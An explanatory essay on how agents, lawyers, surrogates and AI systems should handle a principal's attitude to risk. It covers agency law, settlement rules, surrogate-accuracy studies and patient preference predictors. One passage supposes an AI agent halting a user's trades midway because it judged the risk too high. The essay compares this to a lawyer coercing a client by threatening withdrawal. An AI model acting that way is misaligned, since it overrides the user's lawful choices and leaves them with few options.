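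Dana, an imaginary furniture maker, is suing a hotel chain that cancelled a large order. The chain offers her $60,000 to settle. Her lawyer thinks she would have a 50% chance of winning $100,000 at trial and would otherwise get nothing. Leaving aside legal costs, a trial is worth 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000 on average, which is $10,000 less than the settlement. She wants to go to trial anyway.

As with the two treatments, her choice alone does not show why she makes it. She may like the gamble, or think her chance of winning is above 60%. She may need the full $100,000 to repay a loan and keep her workshop, or want a court to say publicly that the chain cheated her. Anyone who advises her should find out her reason before trying to change her mind.

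### An agent under instructions

American courts often rely on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of the general rules for acting on behalf of others. It defines an agent as someone who has agreed to act for a principal under the principal's control. The agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and comply with all lawful instructions. The rule on instructions makes no exception for those that seem bad for the principal.

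Suppose Dana asks her business manager, Luis, to negotiate with the hotel chain and tells him to turn down anything below $100,000. Luis may tell her she is making a mistake, and he may resign, but he is not allowed to accept the $60,000. If he accepts it anyway, the chain may still be able to hold Dana to the deal, provided she said or did something that gave it good reason to believe he had the authority to settle. An agent who exceeds his instructions can commit his principal to a choice she rejected.

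Instructions are often vaguer than Dana's. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces the Restatement's rule for interpreting them. If the agent knows what the principal means by her words, he must follow that meaning. Otherwise he must read them as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty of loyalty. Suppose Dana told Luis only to "get what you can". If he knows from ten years of working with her that she means to fight for every dollar, he should hold out. Someone she hired last week might reasonably think she would want the $60,000.

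This rule favours copying the principal's attitude to risk when the agent knows it, and using a reasonable person's attitude when he doesn't. The second part resembles the "reasonable patient" test that Lady Justice Arden proposed in David James's case. But unlike James, Dana can correct a wrong guess with a phone call, and she can revoke Luis's authority at any time, even if she agreed not to.

### Someone with a power of attorney

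A power of attorney is a document that authorizes someone, often a relative, to manage the affairs of another person, called the principal. Many American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law for these documents. The West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* requires the holder to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the holder actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. The document cannot remove this duty. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) is worded almost identically.

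The holder of a power of attorney follows the same order as a medical surrogate, but may be acting for someone who can still decide. According to the comments accompanying the Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, a power takes effect immediately unless the document provides otherwise. Suppose Dana has given her brother Marco a general power, which covers claims and litigation, so he could settle with the hotel chain in her name. While she has capacity, she can still tell him to refuse the offer, and his position is much like Luis's.

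Then Dana has a severe stroke. Luis's authority ends once he learns that she has permanently lost capacity or that a court has found that she lacks it. Marco's authority continues, because a written power can survive the principal's incapacity. He also takes her place in dealing with her lawyer, as Whitton (2013) explains in *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*. Whitton was the scholar in charge of drafting the model law.

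Marco knows that Dana wanted to refuse the $60,000, but she decided that when she could still earn a living. She now needs nursing care, and losing at trial would hurt her much more. Whitton warns that written expectations can fix a principal's wishes as they were at the time of writing. She also points out that the model law doesn't make clear whether "reasonable expectations" covers only specific instructions or also a principal's general values and preferences.

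Whitton and the law professor Lawrence Frolik proposed a version of the medical order for court-appointed guardians. Whitton also recommends it for powers of attorney. If the person's specific directions don't cover a decision, the decision-maker considers their general statements, past actions and values before using best interest. Under this approach, Marco could still go to trial if Dana had often taken serious risks when she had bills she might not be able to pay. If he knows nothing that bears on her new situation, he would follow her best interest, which favours the $60,000. While she was capable of deciding, he had no authority to make that choice against her wishes.

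### A lawyer

Lawyers have a more specific rule. The American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021) sets out the model rule, under which a lawyer "shall abide by a client's decision whether to settle a matter". Dana's lawyer should explain the offer and the odds, and may argue strongly for taking the money, but may not accept the offer against her wishes.

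Clatterbuck and her co-authors class lawyers and personal assistants as representatives, whose job is to act as their clients would. They contrast representatives with tools, which people use only to get a good result, and they think the deferential view fits representatives best. The settlement rule supports this view, but it governs only what the lawyer does. A lawyer can refuse the $60,000 for Dana and still tell her that a trial is a poor bet. An AI agent could likewise act on its user's attitude to risk without adopting it in its advice.

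The rules are less clear about when a lawyer may withdraw. Kim explains in *Refusing to Settle* (2012) that until 2002, the American Bar Association's rule let a lawyer withdraw if the client insisted on an objective the lawyer considered "imprudent". The association dropped that word because it allowed lawyers to win almost any argument with a client by threatening to leave. Lawyers may now withdraw over a "fundamental disagreement", but courts differ on whether refusing a settlement counts as one. In 1985, a federal judge in New York made a lawyer stay with clients who had turned down an offer. Twenty years later, another judge in the same district ruled that such a refusal was not a good enough reason to withdraw, but let the lawyer withdraw anyway because a lawyer with no interest in the case would serve the client badly.

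An adviser who refuses to help at the last minute can come close to overriding the client's decision. In *Nehad v. Mukasey* (2008), an asylum seeker said that two hours before a hearing, his lawyer called his claim weak and said he would stop representing him after that day. The client agreed to leave the country voluntarily, then challenged the agreement. The federal appeals court found that the lawyer had pressured him, and held that lawyers may not pressure clients to settle by threatening to withdraw. An AI agent that stopped halfway through a series of trades because it judged the risk too high could leave its user with similarly few options.

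Settlement is a decision about what the client wants from the case. The lawyer has more freedom in choosing how to achieve it, but must still consult the client. The comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.2 Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority* note that clients usually defer to their lawyers on technical and tactical questions, while lawyers usually defer to clients on expense and harm to other people.

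Separating ends from means does not settle who should decide about risk, because tactical choices can also put the client at risk. Dana's lawyer might call a former hotel manager to testify who would help her case if he stayed calm and ruin it if he lost his temper. That is a tactical choice, but Dana bears the risk, just as she does when she refuses a settlement. Kim mentions a rival view, from the American Law Institute's separate restatement of the law on lawyers, that clients should also control the means because the means affect their interests. The same problem arises when a user tells an AI agent to get her to Denver by Friday evening. A flight with a 35-minute connection is only a means, but she will spend the night at an airport if she misses the connection.

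### An investment adviser or broker

Investment rules address attitudes to risk directly. In the United States, Regulation Best Interest requires a broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer to have a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the customer's best interest. The broker must consider factors including the customer's finances, goals and risk tolerance. Investment advisers, under separate rules, owe their clients a broader duty of care and loyalty. In the European Union, the MiFID II directive requires firms that give advice or manage portfolios to find out a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses.

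A client's risk tolerance can differ from their ability to bear losses. A pensioner may enjoy risky bets but be unable to pay the rent if one fails, while a millionaire may hate the thought of the same loss despite being able to afford it. A recommendation has to suit both the client's tolerance and their finances, so the lower of the two effectively sets the limit. An adviser therefore partly corrects the pensioner's risk attitude, because her finances can rule out a risk she would accept.

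Dana could face the same gamble with her savings. Suppose she takes the $60,000 and wants to put all of it into an options trade with a 50% chance of turning it into $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing everything. An investment adviser could hardly recommend this, however much risk Dana tolerates. Risk tolerance is a reason to accept more risk for a higher average return, and this trade loses $10,000 on average. Under the rules, her tolerance limits how much risk the adviser can recommend, but it doesn't require the adviser to recommend that much.

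Dana can still place the order herself. The American duty applies to recommendations, so a broker who made none may carry out the trade or decline it. A European firm that sells complex products without giving advice must check whether she has the knowledge and experience to understand the risks, and warn her if she doesn't. She may then go ahead if the firm is willing. Neither firm may move her money into bonds against her instructions. A manager she has authorized to trade without asking her should not make the options trade for her, but she can withdraw her money and place the trade elsewhere.

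Many clients do not choose each investment themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that advisers tend to offer expert-managed packages for the sake of higher long-run returns. They also note that a client may fear both losing money this year and having too little at retirement. Bonds ease the first fear and shares may ease the second, so even an adviser who wants to defer to the client has to decide which fear to prioritize or ask the client to choose.

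### The user who is not there

Users of AI agents have the capacity to decide, but they may not be present when the agent makes a choice. If an agent makes forty trades overnight, its user sees none of them until morning. A user who watches every trade without understanding the strategy, or who understands it but has no chance to interrupt an order, is effectively absent too. OpenAI's wallet avoids some of this problem by requiring users to authorize each purchase, provided they pay attention to what they are approving.

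Capable people already have this problem with human agents. Sitkoff (2013) describes agency as a relationship in which a principal engages someone to take discretionary actions that the principal can only partly observe. Principals can rarely spell out in advance what the agent should do in every situation. When Dana's instructions don't cover a situation, her agent has to ask what she would choose if she were there, which is also the factual question in substituted judgment.

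The medical comparison applies only in part, however, because an absent user still has the right to make unwise decisions. Her absence therefore gives the agent no new reason to replace her attitude to risk with a better one. Agency law likewise ends an ordinary agent's authority when the principal permanently loses capacity, but keeps both the authority and her instructions in force while she is asleep or on a plane.

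Two US Supreme Court cases show that a lawyer's freedom to act can depend on whether the client has objected. In both, the lawyer admitted his client's guilt at a murder trial, giving up a small chance of acquittal for what he thought was a better chance of avoiding a death sentence. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), according to slides from the University of Houston, the client never responded when his lawyer suggested the plan, and the Court did not require a new trial. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the client objected strenuously and tried to fire his lawyer, and the Court ordered a new trial. Nixon's lawyer had some freedom to act without an answer, but only after he had raised the plan with his client repeatedly. An AI should not read the same meaning into the silence of a user who never learned that there was a choice.

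An absent user will also come back, so her agent can often wait or send a message. Let *q* be the probability that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* the loss to the user if it is, and *c* the cost of interrupting her. Asking is worthwhile when:

q × L > c

If there is a 10% chance that a user would reject a nonrefundable $900 flight, and a wrong booking would waste the whole fare, the expected loss is $90, which is enough to justify a short message. For a $12 lunch the expected loss is $1.20, and most people would rather not be asked. But an agent that applied this test to each purchase separately could buy $50 of shares in each of 200 companies in the same industry without asking, leaving the user with $10,000 invested in that industry. The agent would have to ask about the total before it started.

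Lawyers can settle such questions ahead of time. According to the comments from the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a client may authorize specific actions at the outset, and the lawyer may then take them without consulting the client again unless circumstances change materially. The client may revoke the authorization at any time.

Suppose the hotel chain's offer expires at 5 p.m. while Dana is on a flight. If she has left no instructions, her lawyer cannot accept it, and she lands with only the 50% chance. That suits Dana, but a more cautious client would have lost a settlement she wanted, so waiting for the principal is not always the safe course. Such a client could have protected herself by telling her lawyer before takeoff to accept anything above $50,000.

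If the chain filed for bankruptcy during the flight, Dana might collect very little even after winning at trial. She told her lawyer to refuse the $60,000 on the assumption that the chain could pay, so the lawyer could no longer safely rely on that instruction. The lawyer would still need her decision before accepting the offer, and should try to reach her or get the deadline extended.

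## How well relatives and predictive models know what patients want

Unlike Dana's lawyer, who can phone her when she lands, the family of an unconscious patient can't ask him what he wants. They can copy his choice only if they can work out what it would have been. Researchers have tested for decades how well relatives do this, and some now propose that a statistical model could do it better.

### How often relatives are right

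Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), pooled the 16 studies they could find, which covered 151 hypothetical scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Patients who could still make decisions read about situations in which they no longer could, and said which treatments they would want. Their surrogates separately predicted those answers. In one scenario, a stroke had left the patient in a coma for months, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. The question was whether doctors should try to revive the patient if their heart stopped.

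Surrogates predicted 68% of the answers correctly. Those whom patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy either. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) cites several studies suggesting that doctors do worse still.

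Patients overestimate how well their relatives and doctors know their wishes. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), Seckler and colleagues asked chronically ill elderly patients whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), both in their current health and with progressive dementia. 87% thought a family member would represent their wishes accurately, and 90% thought their doctor would. Actual agreement ranged from 59% to 88%. Only 16% had discussed the matter with the family member, and 7% with the doctor.

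Later figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies with scenarios involving cognitive impairment, gives a median agreement of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. It also lists two studies in which talking did seem to help. Surrogates in a 1994 study were considerably more accurate if they had discussed the patient's preferences, and those in a 1997 study predicted better if they had listened to the patient talk about values with a researcher.

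Families who discuss death may differ from other families in ways that also make them better at predicting, so a randomized trial is a stronger test. *Advance Directives as Acts of Communication* (Ditto, Danks and colleagues, 2001) reports one with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. The researchers randomly assigned the pairs to five groups. In one group, surrogates predicted unaided. In the other four, they first read an advance directive completed by the patient, which either specified treatments for particular illnesses or described general values. In two of those groups, they also discussed it with the patient before predicting. None of the four groups predicted significantly better than the unaided one for any illness or treatment.

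Discussion did make some of the pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites a finding that surrogates who have had such conversations are less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants. Talking may therefore increase surrogates' confidence more than their accuracy.

### What 68% means

A score of 68% beats a coin toss, but how good it is depends on how much patients differ from each other. If 70 out of 100 patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always answers "refuse" scores 70%. Now suppose that relatives predict refusal for 70 of the same 100 patients and are right about 68 overall.

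| Patients | Stranger's correct answers | Relatives' correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 who would refuse | 70 | 54 |
| 30 who would accept | 0 | 14 |
| All 100 | 70 | 68 |

Researchers often correct for lucky agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for pure luck and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

If the relatives had predicted refusal for 70 patients chosen at random, they would have been right about 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Their kappa is therefore (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.24. In Seckler and colleagues' study, kappa never rose above 0.3, even where raw agreement reached 88%. Kappa can be that low with 88% agreement only if nearly everyone gave the same answer, so that chance alone would have produced agreement at least 83% of the time.

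The relatives in the table correctly predicted the wishes of ten more patients in a hundred than chance would, so *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes too far in calling surrogates no more reliable than chance. But the relatives were no more accurate than someone who assumes every patient wants what most patients want.

But the stranger is wrong about all 30 patients who want the treatment, while the relatives recognize 14 of them. A patient with an unusual attitude to risk does badly under any rule that follows the majority, however accurate it is on average, whereas a relative has at least some chance of knowing that he is unusual.

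A single accuracy score also treats all mistakes as equally bad. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) raises the concern that persuaded the majority in Nancy Cruzan's case, that wrongly letting a patient die is irreversible. Suppose that wrongly withholding treatment is three times as bad as wrongly giving it. The stranger makes the worse mistake 30 times, for a total harm of 30 × 3 = 90. The relatives make each mistake 16 times, for a total of 16 × 3 + 16 = 64. Treating everybody would produce 70 milder mistakes, for a total of 70. On these weights, the relatives do best, although the stranger has a higher accuracy score. Justice Brennan thought some patients dread unwanted treatment, and such patients would weigh the mistakes differently and might prefer the stranger.

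### Projection

Relatives make mistakes partly because they assume the patient wants what they would want themselves. In *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (2001), Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues asked the surrogates of 361 elderly outpatients to predict the patient's wishes and to state their own. The predictions were closer to the surrogates' own wishes than to the patients'.

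Guessing this way makes some sense, because people often resemble their relatives. In the same study, surrogates who predicted what they wanted for themselves were right more often than those who predicted the opposite. But such a guess may reflect little knowledge of the individual. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) suggest that relatives may rely on a shared background. A husband who correctly predicts that his wife would refuse a ventilator may know only what people of their age and religion usually say. Their study tested whether relatives could do better with a broader picture of the person. Members of 90 family pairs ranked 47 statements about the end of life, and the researchers judged the surrogates' predictions of these rankings inadequate too.

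Surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should respect their partners' wishes when deciding for them, but could not entirely set aside their own. The researchers suggest that some of the surrogates' apparent inaccuracy comes from differences in risk preferences, not simply from misjudging what the partner wants.

For example, a woman may know that her husband would want to live if he could still recognize his grandchildren. If the doctors put the chance of that at 10%, she may think his case is hopeless, while he would have thought that chance worth a month on a ventilator. She understands his goal but misjudges the odds he would accept. Talking about what makes his life worth living wouldn't correct her mistake unless they also talked about chances.

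Most accuracy studies cannot show how often this happens. Many of their scenarios describe recovery as "unlikely" without giving a number, so a husband and wife may disagree either because they imagined different odds or because they would accept different odds.

### Hypothetical answers and changed minds

All these studies treat the patient's answer to a questionnaire as the correct one. Researchers have no way to compare that answer with what the patient wants once incapacitated. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned treatments needed to save or prolong life, so its 68% figure may not apply to choices between two operations or two nursing homes.

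Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, when they are grieving and have to absorb complicated medical facts. But in real cases surrogates can also question the doctors, compare memories with other relatives and change their minds over several days, which a questionnaire doesn't allow. *When Life Imitates Art (2014)* compares the accuracy studies to the *Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guess each other's answers, and argues that the studies have distracted scholars from how surrogates actually decide.

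Patients may also base their answers on mistaken odds. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey of 1,469 Swiss adults aged 58 or over. About 65% wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart or breathing stopped. The researchers also asked how likely a 70-year-old given CPR outside hospital is to survive until discharge. The actual chance in Switzerland is below 8%, but only 9.3% of respondents chose the lowest option, 0% to 25%.

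Respondents who chose that option were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR, after the researchers adjusted for age, health and other differences. The survey alone cannot show that knowing the odds changed their minds. But in earlier studies where researchers told people the odds before asking, most did not want CPR.

Suppose a woman correctly predicts that her father would tick "yes" to CPR, but he wrongly thinks that half of patients survive it. The studies would count her prediction as accurate. But if he would tick "no" after learning the true odds, she hasn't predicted what he would choose in his actual situation. A relative who knows the odds and how cautious he is might predict "no", be marked wrong, and still serve him better.

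Some patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a review by Auriemma and colleagues in which most patients kept the same preferences about end-of-life care over time, but about 30% changed them unpredictably. Any surrogate who relies on old conversations may therefore misjudge what the patient wants now, and an advance directive that was accurate when signed may be out of date.

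### Whether patients want an exact match

The accuracy studies assume that patients want surrogates to reproduce their answers. In 1992, Sehgal and colleagues tested that assumption in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* They asked 150 patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway doctors and surrogates should have to override that answer if overriding it were in the patient's best interests. Of the patients, 39% allowed no leeway, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway.

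Other groups were more willing to let someone else decide. Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked hospital patients whether, if they lost capacity, they would rather have their own stated preferences about resuscitation followed or have their family and doctor decide. About 71% of very old patients and 78% of seriously ill ones preferred to leave it to family and doctor. In *Micromanaging Death* (2005), Hawkins, Ditto and colleagues found that few of the older adults they interviewed wanted to specify individual treatments, and most wanted their surrogate to have some room for judgment.

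A surrogate who departs from a patient's questionnaire answer may therefore be doing what the patient asked. But patients can grant leeway for different reasons. One may trust his wife to respond to facts he couldn't foresee, while expecting her to be as cautious as he always was. Another may want to spare his wife guilt and would accept whatever risk she could live with. Only the second patient has given his wife permission to use her own risk attitude, and the questions in these surveys didn't distinguish between the two reasons.

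Of the dialysis patients, 39% wanted to give relatives no leeway to override their answers and 31% wanted to give complete leeway. A hospital would therefore go against many patients' wishes whether it always followed their answers or always let relatives override them. Doctors can avoid much of this by asking patients about leeway when they ask about treatment.

### Predicting from other people's answers

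If relatives predict a patient's wishes barely better than someone who knows what most patients want, better data about patients might produce more accurate predictions than relatives do. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues proposed that a doctor enter the patient's condition and characteristics into a computer, which would use similar people's answers to estimate the chance that the patient wanted a treatment.

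The researchers didn't have enough data to build this, so they tested a much simpler rule based on opinion polls. In one poll, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other surveys suggested that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1% chance of an acceptable life. The rule therefore predicted that patients would want treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Where a scenario gave no numbers, the researchers predicted acceptance if it described the prospects positively and refusal if it described them negatively.

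The rule used no information about individual patients and was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% of the same cases for surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because the usable scenarios were easier, involving familiar situations such as a coma.

But the 1% threshold assigns every patient the same attitude to risk. A man who would refuse weeks of intensive care for a one-in-fifty chance of recovery would get it anyway, because his odds are above the threshold. Shalowitz and colleagues recognized that patients might accept almost any chance of full health but insist on better odds when the likely result included a serious disability. A better predictor would need data on what odds different people would accept for each outcome, which requires survey questions with explicit probabilities.

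In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a detailed proposal for a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical or AI model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and about their choices in many medical scenarios. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the predictor. Its prediction could only inform the discussion, or it could decide the treatment unless the surrogate objected. In the most powerful role, the prediction would prevail unless there were compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

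Surrogates seem to prefer the first of these. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates, of whom 21 supported using a predictor. These 21 generally wanted surrogates to decide how to use it, and worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care. The other five saw no use for a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

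Starke, Schopp and colleagues, in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), built the first patient preference predictor based on machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing and trained three models to predict whether each person would want CPR. The simplest model used demographic facts, the second used information that a medical record would probably contain, and the third added more detail about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds of testing on people left out of that round's training.

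The comparison with partners is encouraging because it concerns the same people and the same question, but the best model's score is less impressive. About 65% of Meier and colleagues' respondents, who came from the Swiss part of the same survey, wanted CPR. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811 participants, always answering "resuscitate" would have been right about 65% of the time, and the best model would have avoided only about one in six of the resulting mistakes. The model may also have learned to reproduce answers based on overly optimistic expectations of survival.

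### A model of one patient

Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor also object that it does not base decisions on the patient's own values, even when its predictions are correct. For example, it might recommend withdrawing a man's ventilator because most men like him would refuse it. In 2024, the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues responded by proposing a *personalized patient preference predictor* (P4). They would take a large language model and train it further on one patient's emails, social media posts, medical records or answers to interview questions. Doctors and relatives could then ask this "digital psychological twin" about a treatment.

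In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply to the many criticisms of their proposal and acknowledge that nobody has yet completed and tested such a system. To show that it is feasible, they cite an AI study with an accuracy of about 85%, and argue that a P4 with similar accuracy would be much better than most human surrogates. The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani, one of their critics, puts the same study's accuracy at 84% and argues that this is too low to support their case.

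For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model then predicted each person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. It got 68.85% of them right. When the participants took the same survey again two weeks later, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers. The researchers divided 68.85% by 81.25% to get 0.85, which is the model's accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency.

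That adjustment is a sensible way to allow for people's inconsistency, but the result can't be compared with the 68% for surrogates, which isn't adjusted. If patients repeated their own answers 80% of the time, surrogates who matched 68% of them would also score 0.68 / 0.80 = 85%. The raw scores aren't directly comparable either. The survey questions offered 3.7 possible answers on average, so random guessing would have been right only 27% of the time, compared with 50% for a yes-or-no question about treatment. None of the tests asked participants to choose a medical treatment.

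A model given a participant's interview scored 0.85 on the adjusted measure, compared with 0.71 for one given only the participant's age, gender, race and political ideology. But in five economic games, which participants played for real money, the interviews gave no significant advantage.

In a later version of the study, which used the much newer model Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues matched 69.4% of the survey answers using only interviews, and about three percentage points more when they added other survey responses. Choices in the games were still hard to predict, and none of the simulations they prompted did better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that would maximize their earnings. The games mainly tested sharing, trust and cooperation, so they don't measure risk attitude directly. Still, the results suggest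 that a model can predict many of a person's opinions without being able to predict what that person will do when something is at stake.

### Quoting the patient instead

Marchegiani's main argument in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) is a dilemma about what a P4 could add in the case of Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed. If Alice recently messaged a friend that she could imagine nothing worse, her family should read the message itself, because a model trained on it would lose the date, the tone and the identity of the friend. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model would still produce an answer from patterns in other people's writing, and her family might mistake it for her own view.

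Evidence of what a patient wants will often conflict. Marchegiani imagines that Alice spent years telling her family that withdrawing life support was a sin, as her church taught, but recently told a friend that she had begun to doubt this. She kept repeating the old view to her relatives because she feared their judgment. A model trained on all her messages would probably repeat the view that appeared most often.

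Marchegiani therefore proposes a *patient preference retriever*. It would search a patient's messages and records for statements that bear on the decision, then quote them with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The patient's relatives and doctors would decide what the statements meant. Marchegiani admits that this is worse for privacy. A search could reveal to Alice's family that she doubted their faith or had an affair, and could also expose what other people wrote to her in private. One possible safeguard is to have an impartial person bound by confidentiality read the results first.

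The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because much of the evidence about a person is indirect. In the later version of their study, Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews contained an explicit answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a model could infer that a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. The simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the individual's answers 73% of the time and those of a model told nothing about the person 64% of the time, so they weren't just giving the answers people in general would give. A P4 might likewise combine many small clues about a patient that no single quotation would reveal.

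Marchegiani reasonably replies that Park and colleagues put each interview directly into the model's instructions, and a lifetime of messages would probably be too long for that. She expects a model trained on the messages to be less accurate. The later results give some reason to doubt this. A model that the researchers trained on participants' interviews and survey answers predicted personality scores about as well as the one they only prompted. But it was also trained on participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict, and a P4 for one patient would usually have no comparable answers to learn from.

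One weakness of a retriever is that relatives have to interpret what it finds. In the trial by Ditto and colleagues, surrogates who read a directive the patient had written for this purpose predicted the patient's wishes no better than surrogates who had not read one. Scattered messages would usually be harder to interpret than a directive. If Alice's parents think that withdrawing life support is a sin, they may easily decide that her doubts were a passing mood. A doctor could challenge them more easily with a retriever, because everyone could see the same words, but that advantage needs testing too.

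Quotations are also likely to be vague about risk. In Marchegiani's example of what a retriever might find, Alice writes that the worst thing would be "pulling the plug if there's still hope". Her doctors can't know from this whether she would count a 2% chance of recovery as hope. A P4 could offer a number, but unless Alice's other messages showed which odds she accepted, the number would be based mostly on other people. Her family could trust it too much because it came from a model of Alice.

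Earp and colleagues' reply appeared a month before Marchegiani's article but addresses several of the same worries. They regard the danger that a model will fall back on its general training as a technical problem that better training might solve. They would use a P4 only alongside relatives, and would let families decline to consult it. They also argue that critics should compare it with current practice, in which relatives are often wrong and some patients have none. They answer the suggestion that the money would be better spent on advance directives by pointing out that decades of campaigning have persuaded too few people to write them.

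They propose to test a P4 much as researchers have tested relatives, by comparing its predictions with what capable people say they would want, which would at least allow a fair comparison of the two. But they also agree with a critic in the reply that a P4 should not aim to predict what the patient would have chosen. If a patient used to refuse injections because of a morbid fear of needles, they would not want the model to recommend refusing them. They think it should identify the treatment that fits her deeper values.

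A P4 built in this way would therefore do some correcting, and the proposed test would count its prediction as wrong whenever the P4 corrected for a fear that had shaped the patient's answer. The difficulty is greater for risk, because someone who turns down a 10% chance of disaster may be acting on a fear like the fear of needles or on a considered view about how to live. The designers would have to decide which before they could define an accurate prediction.

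### Whether inaccuracy counts against the standard

Relatives' mistakes do not refute the moral claim that surrogates should follow the patient's choice, which Wilkinson and colleagues treat separately. Some doctors have nonetheless concluded from the accuracy studies that substituted judgment is unsound. The 2006 review concluded more narrowly that accuracy cannot justify relying on relatives. The reviewers went on to look for better predictors because they still thought the patient's preferences mattered.

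Asking surrogates what a patient would want can be better than ignoring the patient, even though surrogates are sometimes wrong. In the table of 100 patients, relatives correctly identified 14 of the 30 who wanted an unpopular treatment, while a doctor who gave everyone the usual option would have missed all 30. Switching to the best-interests standard wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because what is best for a patient can also depend on which risks he would accept.

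Changeable answers are a more serious problem for the standard itself. If a man would have accepted an operation on Monday and refused it on Thursday, with no new information in between, his wife cannot work out which answer is correct by knowing him better. The same is true if he never formed a view about what odds he would accept. She can still rule out choices he would clearly have rejected, but she needs some other reason to choose among the rest.

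Another difficulty is that some patients want to give their relatives leeway. If a patient would have told his wife to decide for herself, she respects his wishes by doing so, even if she chooses differently than he would have. Substituted judgment then supports her authority to decide without requiring her to match his answer, but the accuracy studies would still count a mismatch as a mistake.

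## How well an AI agent can learn and follow a person's risk attitude

To copy a user's risk attitude, an AI agent must learn it and then act on it. Researchers have found problems at both stages.

### Four ways to find out

The simplest way to learn a person's risk attitude is to ask. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a survey by Dohmen and colleagues in which about 22,000 Germans rated their willingness to take risks. Their answers to this one question gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general tendencies. Questions about particular events work less well, because people forget details and remember unusual or unpleasant experiences best. For example, a traveller may remember the one flight she missed but forget how early she arrived for thirty others.

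An agent can also offer the user a series of gambles, as Holt and Laury did with their ten pairs of lotteries. The gambles need not involve money. Clatterbuck and colleagues, for example, describe a choice between two flights. The first has a long layover and takes 14 hours with probability 0.4 or 16 hours with probability 0.6. The second has a short layover and takes 8 hours with probability 0.4 or 20 hours with probability 0.6. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who cares only about the average would be indifferent. By making one flight slower until the user switches to the other, an agent could measure how much extra travel time the user would accept for a more predictable journey.

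A third method is to observe what the user does. A trading agent with access to an investor's past trades does not depend on the investor's memory, and it learns from the kind of decision it will have to make. But the record may not show which options the investor considered, or whether the investor made a choice at all. Someone who has held shares in a single company for ten years may enjoy the risk, or may have forgotten the account.

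Finally, users can write instructions, such as "book me a table, and don't take chances". This works only if they know their own attitude and can describe it, and if the agent can turn "don't take chances" into odds.

### Why the methods disagree

Holt and Laury reviewed the experimental evidence in 2014 and found that different tests rank the same people differently, so the most cautious person on one test may be only average on another. People's answers also depend on whether they choose between two gambles or put a price on each, and on whether the experimenter describes results as gains or losses. Some of this variation is probably error, since many people find such questions hard.

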